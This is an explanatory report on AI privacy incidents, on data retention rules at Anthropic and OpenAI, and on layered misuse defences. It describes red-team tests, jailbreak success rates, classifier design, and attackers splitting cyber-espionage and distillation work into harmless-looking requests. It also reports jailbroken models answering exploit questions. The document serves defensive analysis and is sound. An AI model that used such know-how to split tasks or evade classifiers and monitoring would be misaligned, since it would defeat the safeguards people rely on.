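The ChatGPT fault had its largest legal consequences in Italy. Press reports about the fault led the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, to open an inquiry. On 30 March 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in the country.

The authority's response to the nine-hour fault soon went well beyond the leak itself. On 11 April it agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object, and add an age check. It also had to stop claiming its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their chats. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it now relied on legitimate interests and had given users a form for opting out of training, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre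 2024* (2024).

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Only one of its findings concerned the leak. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, reports that the fault affected 440 Italian users and that the authority blamed OpenAI for not reporting the leak to it. The GDPR normally requires companies to do so within 72 hours. The other findings concerned the legal basis for training, unclear privacy information, missing age checks and an earlier campaign that OpenAI had not carried out as ordered.

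A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, it annulled the Italian authority's whole decision because the authority no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers to one lead authority for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and Ireland's authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open.

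The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge disagreed (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), relying on an opinion from the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. If jurisdiction depended on whether a violation had ended, a court would have to examine the violation before it knew who could judge it. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

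The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. PPC Land notes that critics have long accused that authority of acting slowly against large technology companies. Three years after the leak, OpenAI had changed its practices under a temporary ban, but the fine had been annulled. The ban was more effective because it immediately cut OpenAI off from a market.

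Regulators also acted against DeepSeek, though mainly for reasons other than the open database. On 30 January 2025, a day after Wiz published its findings, Italy's authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, mainly because DeepSeek had given inadequate answers about what it collected and had denied that European law applied to it. South Korea had new downloads of the app suspended from February to April that year, and Berlin's data protection commissioner later reported the app to Apple and Google over transfers of data to China.

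### How much growth explains

Launch pressure plausibly contributed to the DeepSeek exposure, and heavy traffic could have worsened the ChatGPT fault, but there is no direct evidence that growth caused either company's mistake. Launch pressure explains little about the Mixpanel theft or the shared chats, and the intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on a period of high demand.

These exposures involved outside software or suppliers more often than overload. The ChatGPT fault involved an open-source program, Mixpanel was a contractor, and both intrusions in 2026 began with other companies' products. A fast-growing developer may check such products less carefully than a slower-growing one before adopting them, but long-established companies rely on them too.

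This handful of incidents can't settle the matter, because it includes only those that somebody found and made public. Researchers and journalists watch famous developers most closely, so fast-growing companies would appear often on the list even if they were no more careless than others. Bug bounties add to this effect by paying people to look. If a thief quietly copies a database, the theft may never appear on the list.

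A better test would compare exposures per million users, or per billion requests, in the weeks after a launch with those in ordinary weeks at the same company. The capacity shortages of 2026 would be a good period to study. So far no known leak of user data has been traced to them, but a caching fault that showed a few users someone else's chat title could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison would also need counts of such small faults, which developers don't publish.

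## Keeping data to catch misuse

The surest way for a developer to avoid leaking a conversation is not to keep it. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want this, and approved business customers can get it through a zero data retention agreement. But a developer that keeps nothing sees each request once and on its own, which makes some attacks hard to recognise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they could be part of a plan for a break-in.

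### What "zero" covers

Under a zero data retention agreement, a customer's text still passes through the developer's computers, where classifiers can check it, but the developer does not store it afterwards. The agreement is separate from the promise not to train on business customers' data.

The word "zero" has exceptions. US law requires developers to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, so OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags until a person has checked them, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Other exceptions, which OpenAI lists in its documentation for developers, depend on how customers use the service:

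- Some features need storage to work. If a customer uploads a file or asks OpenAI to maintain a running conversation, OpenAI may keep the material until the customer deletes it.
- OpenAI's chips may hold an encrypted form of the model's work on a prompt for up to 24 hours, which saves processing the same long text twice.
- If the model uses another company's tool, that company's rules apply to whatever the tool receives.

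The agreement also covers only the content of requests and answers. OpenAI distinguishes this content from data derived from it, such as a classifier's result. A developer could therefore know that an account had set off a cybersecurity classifier 40 times without having any of the prompts.

### Anthropic's rule of June 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it required every prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days, and said the same would apply to future models of similar or higher capability. The rule covered access through cloud companies and overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything other than safety. It also said it would log all human access to the data and delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases". It expected the records to help it find harmless requests that its classifiers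 had blocked by mistake.

Little changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, or for businesses on its ordinary API terms, which already allowed up to 30 days' storage. The main change was for organisations with zero retention, which could keep it for older Claude models but had to turn on storage in any workspace where they wanted to use Fable.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, no Anthropic employee can read the records. ("Covered models" are those under the rule, so far every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 onwards.) If an automated system flags a conversation as potentially harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

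Anthropic exempts material from deletion if its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The exemption for flagged material probably matters most to security companies, because their ordinary work looks much like an attack. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also describes the retention period as "at least 30 days".

The customer's route to the model determines who holds the records. When a customer uses Fable through Amazon Bedrock, the data stays with Amazon, and Google likewise keeps the data from Google Cloud's equivalent service. But Amazon also offers Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data. Leaving the data with the cloud provider suits a bank that already trusts Amazon with its files, but an attacker who sends half of a project through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's own API splits the evidence between Amazon and Anthropic.

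### The argument for storing conversations

Anthropic's case rests on four premises:

1. People can split serious misuse into requests that each look harmless.
2. Only stored records reveal the pattern.
3. Thirty days is long enough to find the pattern, and no longer than necessary.
4. Nothing less intrusive would work as well.

Some simple arithmetic shows why it helps to look at many requests together. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. If each such request counts as independent evidence, then after *n* of them:

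odds that the account belongs to an attacker = starting odds × 2ⁿ

After one request, the odds of misuse are about 2 to 10,000, which is too low to act on. They reach about 1.6 to 1 after 14 requests and more than 100 to 1 after 20. These numbers are invented, and real requests are not independent evidence, since a professional security tester might well send all 20. High odds are therefore a reason to investigate what the account's requests were for.

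This calculation also gives some reason to doubt that developers need stored conversations. A developer can keep a running score by storing only one number per account and discarding the text. But without the text, the developer could not search last week's requests for a newly discovered warning sign, or tell that two accounts had been asking about the same company.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

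Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented example of split misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the attempts succeeded.

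The group's software divided each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate instances of Claude without the wider context. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. This is strong evidence that attackers can split serious misuse into parts that look harmless.

The attack is weaker evidence that a developer needs stored text to notice the pattern. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, so looking across requests clearly mattered. But a developer could see some of the signs it describes by counting and measuring requests, without reading or keeping their contents. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and far more data went into the model than text came out.

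The text was probably more useful after detection. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It has not said how many accounts the group used. Anthropic could have learned little from request counts alone about whom to warn or what the attackers had taken.

### Distillation campaigns

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. In June, it made a similar accusation against people linked to Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, which eWeek described in *Anthropic Accuses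 Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Included in the total below |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Included in the total below |
| The three together | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba campaign allegedly ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily match that rate, so a developer checking accounts one by one could miss the campaign. Resellers made detection even harder in the earlier campaigns. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

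Here too, Anthropic relied heavily on information other than the text. It traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in DeepSeek's case it also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Some of this would remain available under zero data retention. But Anthropic needed the prompts themselves to see that hundreds of coordinated accounts were sending variations of the same request, and to identify which of Claude's abilities they were after.

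The distillation cases also complicate Anthropic's promise to use stored data only for safety. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety problem because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but preventing distillation also protects Anthropic from competitors, so a customer might consider this use of their data commercial.

Anthropic detected the espionage and distillation campaigns without the June rule, and has not said that any of them used an account with zero retention. The campaigns are therefore evidence that records are useful, but not that zero retention seriously limited Anthropic's ability to detect misuse. An attacker would also find such an account inconvenient as cover, because Anthropic would have to approve the customer first.

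Stolen credentials are a more plausible route. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys from companies' software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If thieves used the key of a bank with zero retention, Anthropic would have far less data to investigate, even though the bank had done nothing wrong.

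That report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, none of it involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The new safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have found older models good enough. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. It's hard to attribute the lack of other cases to the storage rule in particular, because Fable had several new safeguards and was available for only part of the period.

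### Why 30 days?

Criminals used the stolen key for three weeks, which fits within a 30-day retention window, but the alleged Alibaba campaign lasted longer. By its last day, records from its first two weeks would already have been deleted, unless Anthropic had flagged them. Losing those records would matter little in a campaign that repeats the same kind of request millions of times, because any week of it looks much like any other. A patient attacker is harder to catch, because someone who took one step every two weeks would never have more than three steps on record at once.

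A longer window would catch more of these slow attacks, but it would also leave more data for a thief to steal or a court to demand. Anthropic appears not to have published an estimate of how many attacks it would miss with a seven-day window, or how many more it would catch with a 90-day one. Thirty days is also the usual limit for ordinary API records at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic may have chosen it as much from convention as from evidence about attacks.

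### Objections from customers

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the businesses the company later consulted generally understood why storing data helped security, but many found it difficult to use models that required it.

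For many regulated companies, the problem was practical. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and arrange new audits. Legal privilege, financial rules and drug-safety rules can also restrict who may read a document, even if the reader is trustworthy. A promise to limit access to a few Anthropic employees does not help if the law bars all of them.

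Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) objected that the rule overrode agreements companies had already negotiated and gave them no way to opt out. It warned that even a company that refused to use Fable might have its data stored, because its software suppliers could start using the model overnight. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the rule led Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models.

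Forrester also noted that the 30 days matched the period in the White House's executive order, and suggested that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now close together. The matching numbers are weak evidence of a connection, since the order concerns government access to unreleased models, not customers' prompts. But courts and officials can demand stored conversations, as OpenAI found in the New York Times case.

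### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In early September, less than a month after calling storage essential, Anthropic announced an alternative for businesses. Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 organisations, including the largest US banks. If a customer turns on all of its options, it works like this:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into its own cloud storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
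2. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
3. If the systems find something, they send an alert to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

Anthropic describes this as combining the privacy of zero retention with monitoring over time. Anthropic keeps no records, but they still exist in the customer's cloud account, where an intruder could steal them or a court could order the customer to produce them. Most large companies already have to protect sensitive records against both risks, and this arrangement avoids having another company hold the records too.

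Customers take on more work and expense in return. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills for storage and for moving the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a customer's security team also has to handle the alerts. The team will know more than Anthropic about whether an employee had a good reason for a request, though it won't have seen how similar attacks unfolded at other companies.

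The system is well suited to catching rogue employees and people using stolen keys, because the customer also wants to catch them. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, since the alert would go to the attacker. Attacks spread across several customers may also be harder to connect when each customer holds its own records. Limiting the system to organisations that Anthropic has checked reduces both risks. The thousands of fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns would presumably not have qualified.

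In early December, Anthropic was still introducing the system in phases. Until the system is ready, eligible organisations can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not Mythos, with ordinary zero retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw this option. For everyone else, 30-day storage remains the default, so CX Today's headline is overstated.

This temporary arrangement weakens the premise that no less intrusive measure would work. For some customers, Anthropic was willing to go without the records for several months and rely on its real-time classifiers and what it knew about them. It may have judged those customers to be low-risk, or feared losing them to OpenAI. Either way, it no longer considered the original rule necessary for every business.

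### Aggregated analysis and confidential computing

Another way to protect privacy is to study conversations in bulk. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system that uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that employees see general patterns but not the conversations themselves. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that Clio leaves out private details, reports only on groups above a minimum size, and automatically checks that its results don't reveal information about individuals or small groups of customers.

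Clio could help Anthropic notice a new kind of suspicious request spreading, and perhaps a distillation campaign involving thousands of accounts. But a spying operation run from a few accounts might fall below the minimum size. When Anthropic uses Clio in this privacy-protecting way, it doesn't analyse individual customers' behaviour, so it would need another method to find the account to close or the victim to warn. Clio can also only analyse conversations that have been kept long enough for it to process.

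Confidential computing instead lets software examine individual conversations without letting people read them. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a program normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever runs the machine may then be able to read it. With confidential computing, a processor decrypts the data inside a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot inspect. The processor can also produce a signed statement of which program is running there, a process called remote attestation. A customer could check that statement and release its encryption key only to an approved misuse detector, which would share only a warning.

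Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these tools can offer stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. The tools let customers check part of what they would otherwise have to take on trust, though customers must still trust the chip's maker and the detector's design.

Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. If the detector wrongly flags a customer, the developer can't read the conversation to correct the mistake unless the customer shares it. During an attack, investigators may urgently need text they deliberately gave up access to. Each time the developer updates the detector, customers need a way to confirm that the new version is as private as the old one.

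### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, about two weeks before Anthropic's. It also lets automated systems look for patterns across conversations that stay in storage the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI gets a limited signal with the type and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account, which gives it some protection if a customer ignores its alerts. OpenAI can't see the conversation when making that decision unless the customer chooses to share it.

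OpenAI presented this as a way to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models, in contrast to developers that required storage. However, its detailed rules allow it to make particular models ineligible for zero retention after giving a customer written notice, and to apply one of two alternatives. Under Private Retention, it stores encrypted conversations on its own systems and keeps people from reading them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it can store conversations that its classifiers flag and have staff read them.

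| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Who can investigate a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI sees the type and severity |
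| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Automated systems, with human review only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged conversations | OpenAI staff |

The two companies' policies are therefore more alike than they sounded in the announcements. Anthropic requires storage for its strongest models but exempts some customers, while OpenAI offers approved customers zero retention but reserves the right to withdraw it. A business still has good reason to prefer OpenAI's policy, because it can keep its existing arrangement unless OpenAI tells it otherwise, but OpenAI takes a greater risk of learning about a hidden attack too late.

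Google appears not to have published a special retention rule for its strongest Gemini models. It has less need of one while access to Gemini 4 Argon is restricted to users it can identify and hold to individual terms. Google already stores conversations with Fable on its cloud platform because Anthropic requires it.

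## Layered defences: what each layer does and how they combine

Stored conversations mostly help developers catch misuse after the model has answered. Other safeguards act sooner, but all have gaps, so developers use several at once and hope one will catch what another misses. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. OpenAI describes a similar set of safeguards for cybersecurity, and concedes that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without badly hampering defenders.

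The strength of a layered defence depends in large part on whether the layers fail for the same reasons and how many times an attacker can try, so adding more safeguards doesn't necessarily make it stronger.

### Refusal training

A language model's initial training doesn't teach it what to refuse. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and refusals, and reward responses that people or other AI systems judge to be better. The resulting safeguard is part of the model and can take the whole current conversation into account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced.

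Refusal training works well when people make harmful requests plainly. With no other safeguards, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97% of harmful requests in a test covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. The training can be much less effective against people trying to get round it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, blocked only 14% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts without help from classifiers. Refusal training changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place, so a prompt that avoids a refusal can still draw on that knowledge. The model also can't reliably check whether a user who claims to be a security engineer is one.

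This layer is the slowest to change because a developer has to test a model again after retraining it, and the new version can be worse at refusing than the old one. On a similar test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model. In its own app, Anthropic raised Fable 5.1's rate to 99.5% with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

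A developer can change its system prompt without retraining the model. But businesses that use the API write their own system prompts, so they don't get the safeguards in the developer's prompt unless they add them.

### Classifiers built from written rules

Classifiers make an attacker's job harder because a prompt that persuades the model to answer must also get past a separate system. Anthropic's best-documented ones are its Constitutional Classifiers, named after the "constitution", or list of rules in ordinary language, that defines what they should block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how to build them:

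1. Developers write rules that list both forbidden and permitted subjects. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without refusal training writes a large number of requests and answers on each subject.
3. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and imitating the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
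4. Developers train a language model on all this material, along with harmless text, to score how likely a prompt or answer is to be harmful.

The permitted subjects help limit false positives, since a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. The original design had separate input and output classifiers. The output classifier gave a new score after every token, predicting from the text so far whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the score passed a set threshold, the service cut the answer off.

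Developers can change classifiers much faster than they can change the main model. To cover a new danger, they add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier, leaving the main model unchanged. They can also lower the threshold for blocking without retraining, but the classifier will then block more harmless requests.

A classifier gives little protection outside the subjects it was trained on. In the broad test of harmful requests, Fable 5, with its classifiers on, did no better than Mythos 5 (96.9% against 97.1%). This is probably because many of the requests concerned subjects, such as targeted violence, that Fable's new classifiers were not designed to cover.

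Classifiers may also detect misuse only after some of the work is done. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The early turns may have been ordinary programming. If they weren't, an attacker could keep whatever the model had produced before the block.

### Classifier results in 2025 and 2026

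Anthropic first tested a prototype designed to put strong protection ahead of convenience. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of them found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

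A more practical version cut the success rate of the 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, a rise that could be due to chance in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by safeguards for a week. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

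Later testing revealed weaknesses in judging prompts and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the prompt that led to it. This was harder to beat but took 50% more computing power to run. To reduce this, the researchers had a small classifier check every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

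In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation that looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity as the model writes. The model has to produce that activity anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to block the answer. Developers usually have to retrain a probe for each new version of the model, but this can be quick.

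| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Rate per million attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Requests refused in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
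| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

Classifiers now need far less computation than they did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. A developer short of chips during a busy launch would therefore free up very little capacity by switching its classifiers off. Fable 5's classifiers use the same two-stage design, but they cover more subjects and may need more computation.

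The evidence that the final system is also the strongest is weaker, because it rests on few discoveries. If the final system had been no better than the first, testers would have found between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds of testing.

Even a successful jailbreak can leave an attacker with a less capable assistant. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it took a difficult science test. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that somebody may find an attack that does less damage to the model's abilities.

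### Accounts, records and bug bounties

Access controls add information that isn't in the text of a request. Two people can send the same request for an exploit when only one has permission to attack the target. Under an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic manually vetted users before exempting them from its classifiers, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security. Vetting can't rule out a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen key. A developer can cut off one customer immediately, but tightening the entry requirements may mean checking all existing customers again.

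Account monitoring adds a record of each user's past activity. After its 2025 public challenge, Anthropic said that in a real service it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. Monitoring is less useful against patient attackers who rarely trigger a block.

A ban takes effect at once, but the person behind the account can open another. The groups that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude had thousands of accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry group of AI developers, therefore suggests identity checks that make it hard to open several accounts, at least for users who get a less restricted model.

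Reviewing logs later can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic's earlier plan used more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. People can review unclear cases, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that human review is slow, hard to scale and intrusive. If a developer has kept the conversations, it can search them for a new warning sign straight away, but it may find the attack only after the damage is done.

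Bug bounties can uncover holes in the other layers, including ones the developer never thought to look for, but they don't block anything. Someone who would rather use or sell a jailbreak won't report it. How quickly the developer can act on a report depends on which layer needs fixing. Anthropic opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned.

One report from the 2025 prototype test, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak, shows why developers need to test the layers together. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a mistake elsewhere in the system let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

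### When layers fail together

Suppose that a service has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. (These numbers, and those in the next few paragraphs, are only illustrations.) If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that get through is:

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers for a shared reason, such as a subject missing from the training examples for all three. At least 5% then get through, about 50 times as many as before. A developer that tested each layer separately could miss the difference, because each would still stop 90% of attacks.

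Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely help. A layer that caught only half of the attacks in that blind spot would cut the total share of attacks that get through to about 2.5%, even if it was mediocre against other attacks. When choosing a new layer, a developer should therefore care most about how often it stops attacks that have already got past the others.

In the 2025 classifier results, 86% of the jailbreak prompts got past Claude's own training. Adding the classifiers reduced that to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the training.

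Cunningham and colleagues also found that some combinations of layers fail together less often than others. They compared a probe and two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak tests. The stronger classifier's scores were less closely correlated with the probe's than with the other classifier's, and pairing it with the probe stopped more attacks than pairing it with the other classifier. The researchers chose the weight for each score using the same test data, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

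The model and its classifiers learned from similar examples, so they could share blind spots. Account checks probably fail for different reasons, because they rely on identity, payment and behaviour instead of the text of a conversation. An unusual prompt that fools both the model and its classifiers would not help a fraudulent account pass these checks.

### Many tries at a small chance

Even a very good defence can fail if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then after *n* attempts:

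chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts, each with a 0.1% chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once against a program that makes a thousand of them. If the developer closes each account after ten attempts, the attacker needs 100 accounts to have the same chance. Opening them takes time and money, and gives the developer more opportunities to notice the attack.

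Real attempts are not independent. Someone who learns from each failure will improve, while someone who keeps repeating a bad idea may never succeed. This is a reason to limit what attackers can learn as well as how often they can try.

The same arithmetic helps explain why universal jailbreaks worry developers most. If a criminal project needs 20 forbidden answers and each requires its own jailbreak, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, the attacker will need 20,000 attempts on average. If a universal jailbreak is just as hard to find as any one of these, the attacker will need an average of only 1,000 attempts to get all 20 answers.

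At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Classifiers can slow an attack, but Anthropic also needs monitoring to notice the attacker during the delay.

### The tests before Fable 5's launch

Anthropic didn't expect Fable 5's cyber classifiers to be perfect. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. To test them, it wrote a set of realistic attack tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. Several groups then tried to get past the safeguards:

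| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that each worked on a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 | Single harmful cyber requests, alone and with 30 public jailbreaks | The model complied with none |
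| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns on each short task | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days adapting one technique and five trying another | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions and some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |

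The figure in Anthropic's launch announcement of over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak comes from the public bounty. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe, which is good evidence about the design but not a direct test of Fable 5. They also had no API access. Unlike a criminal with an API account, they couldn't run highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

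Anthropic's automated attacker provides the best evidence of improvement because it didn't have these limitations and Anthropic used it on several models. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic also trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated systems, so the classifiers may have been especially effective against this attacker.

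The test with 30 public jailbreaks suggests that someone who copied a known technique from the internet would have got no help with a one-off harmful request. It doesn't show how the safeguards would handle a new technique or a long task.

The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They were still working on a version that might complete long tasks when Anthropic released the model. The institute cautioned that it had spent much of the time adapting its methods to this kind of test, so the hours don't measure how strong the safeguards were.

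After the government suspended the models, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK institute and others had found no universal jailbreak. The statement matches the results in the system card but leaves out the institute's progress towards one, which Anthropic had disclosed at launch in the system card and, briefly, in its announcement.

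### Later Fable models, Astra and Gemini

By September, Anthropic had still found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, its highest grade, for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. On a revised set of tasks, its automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The testing company 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used its own automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

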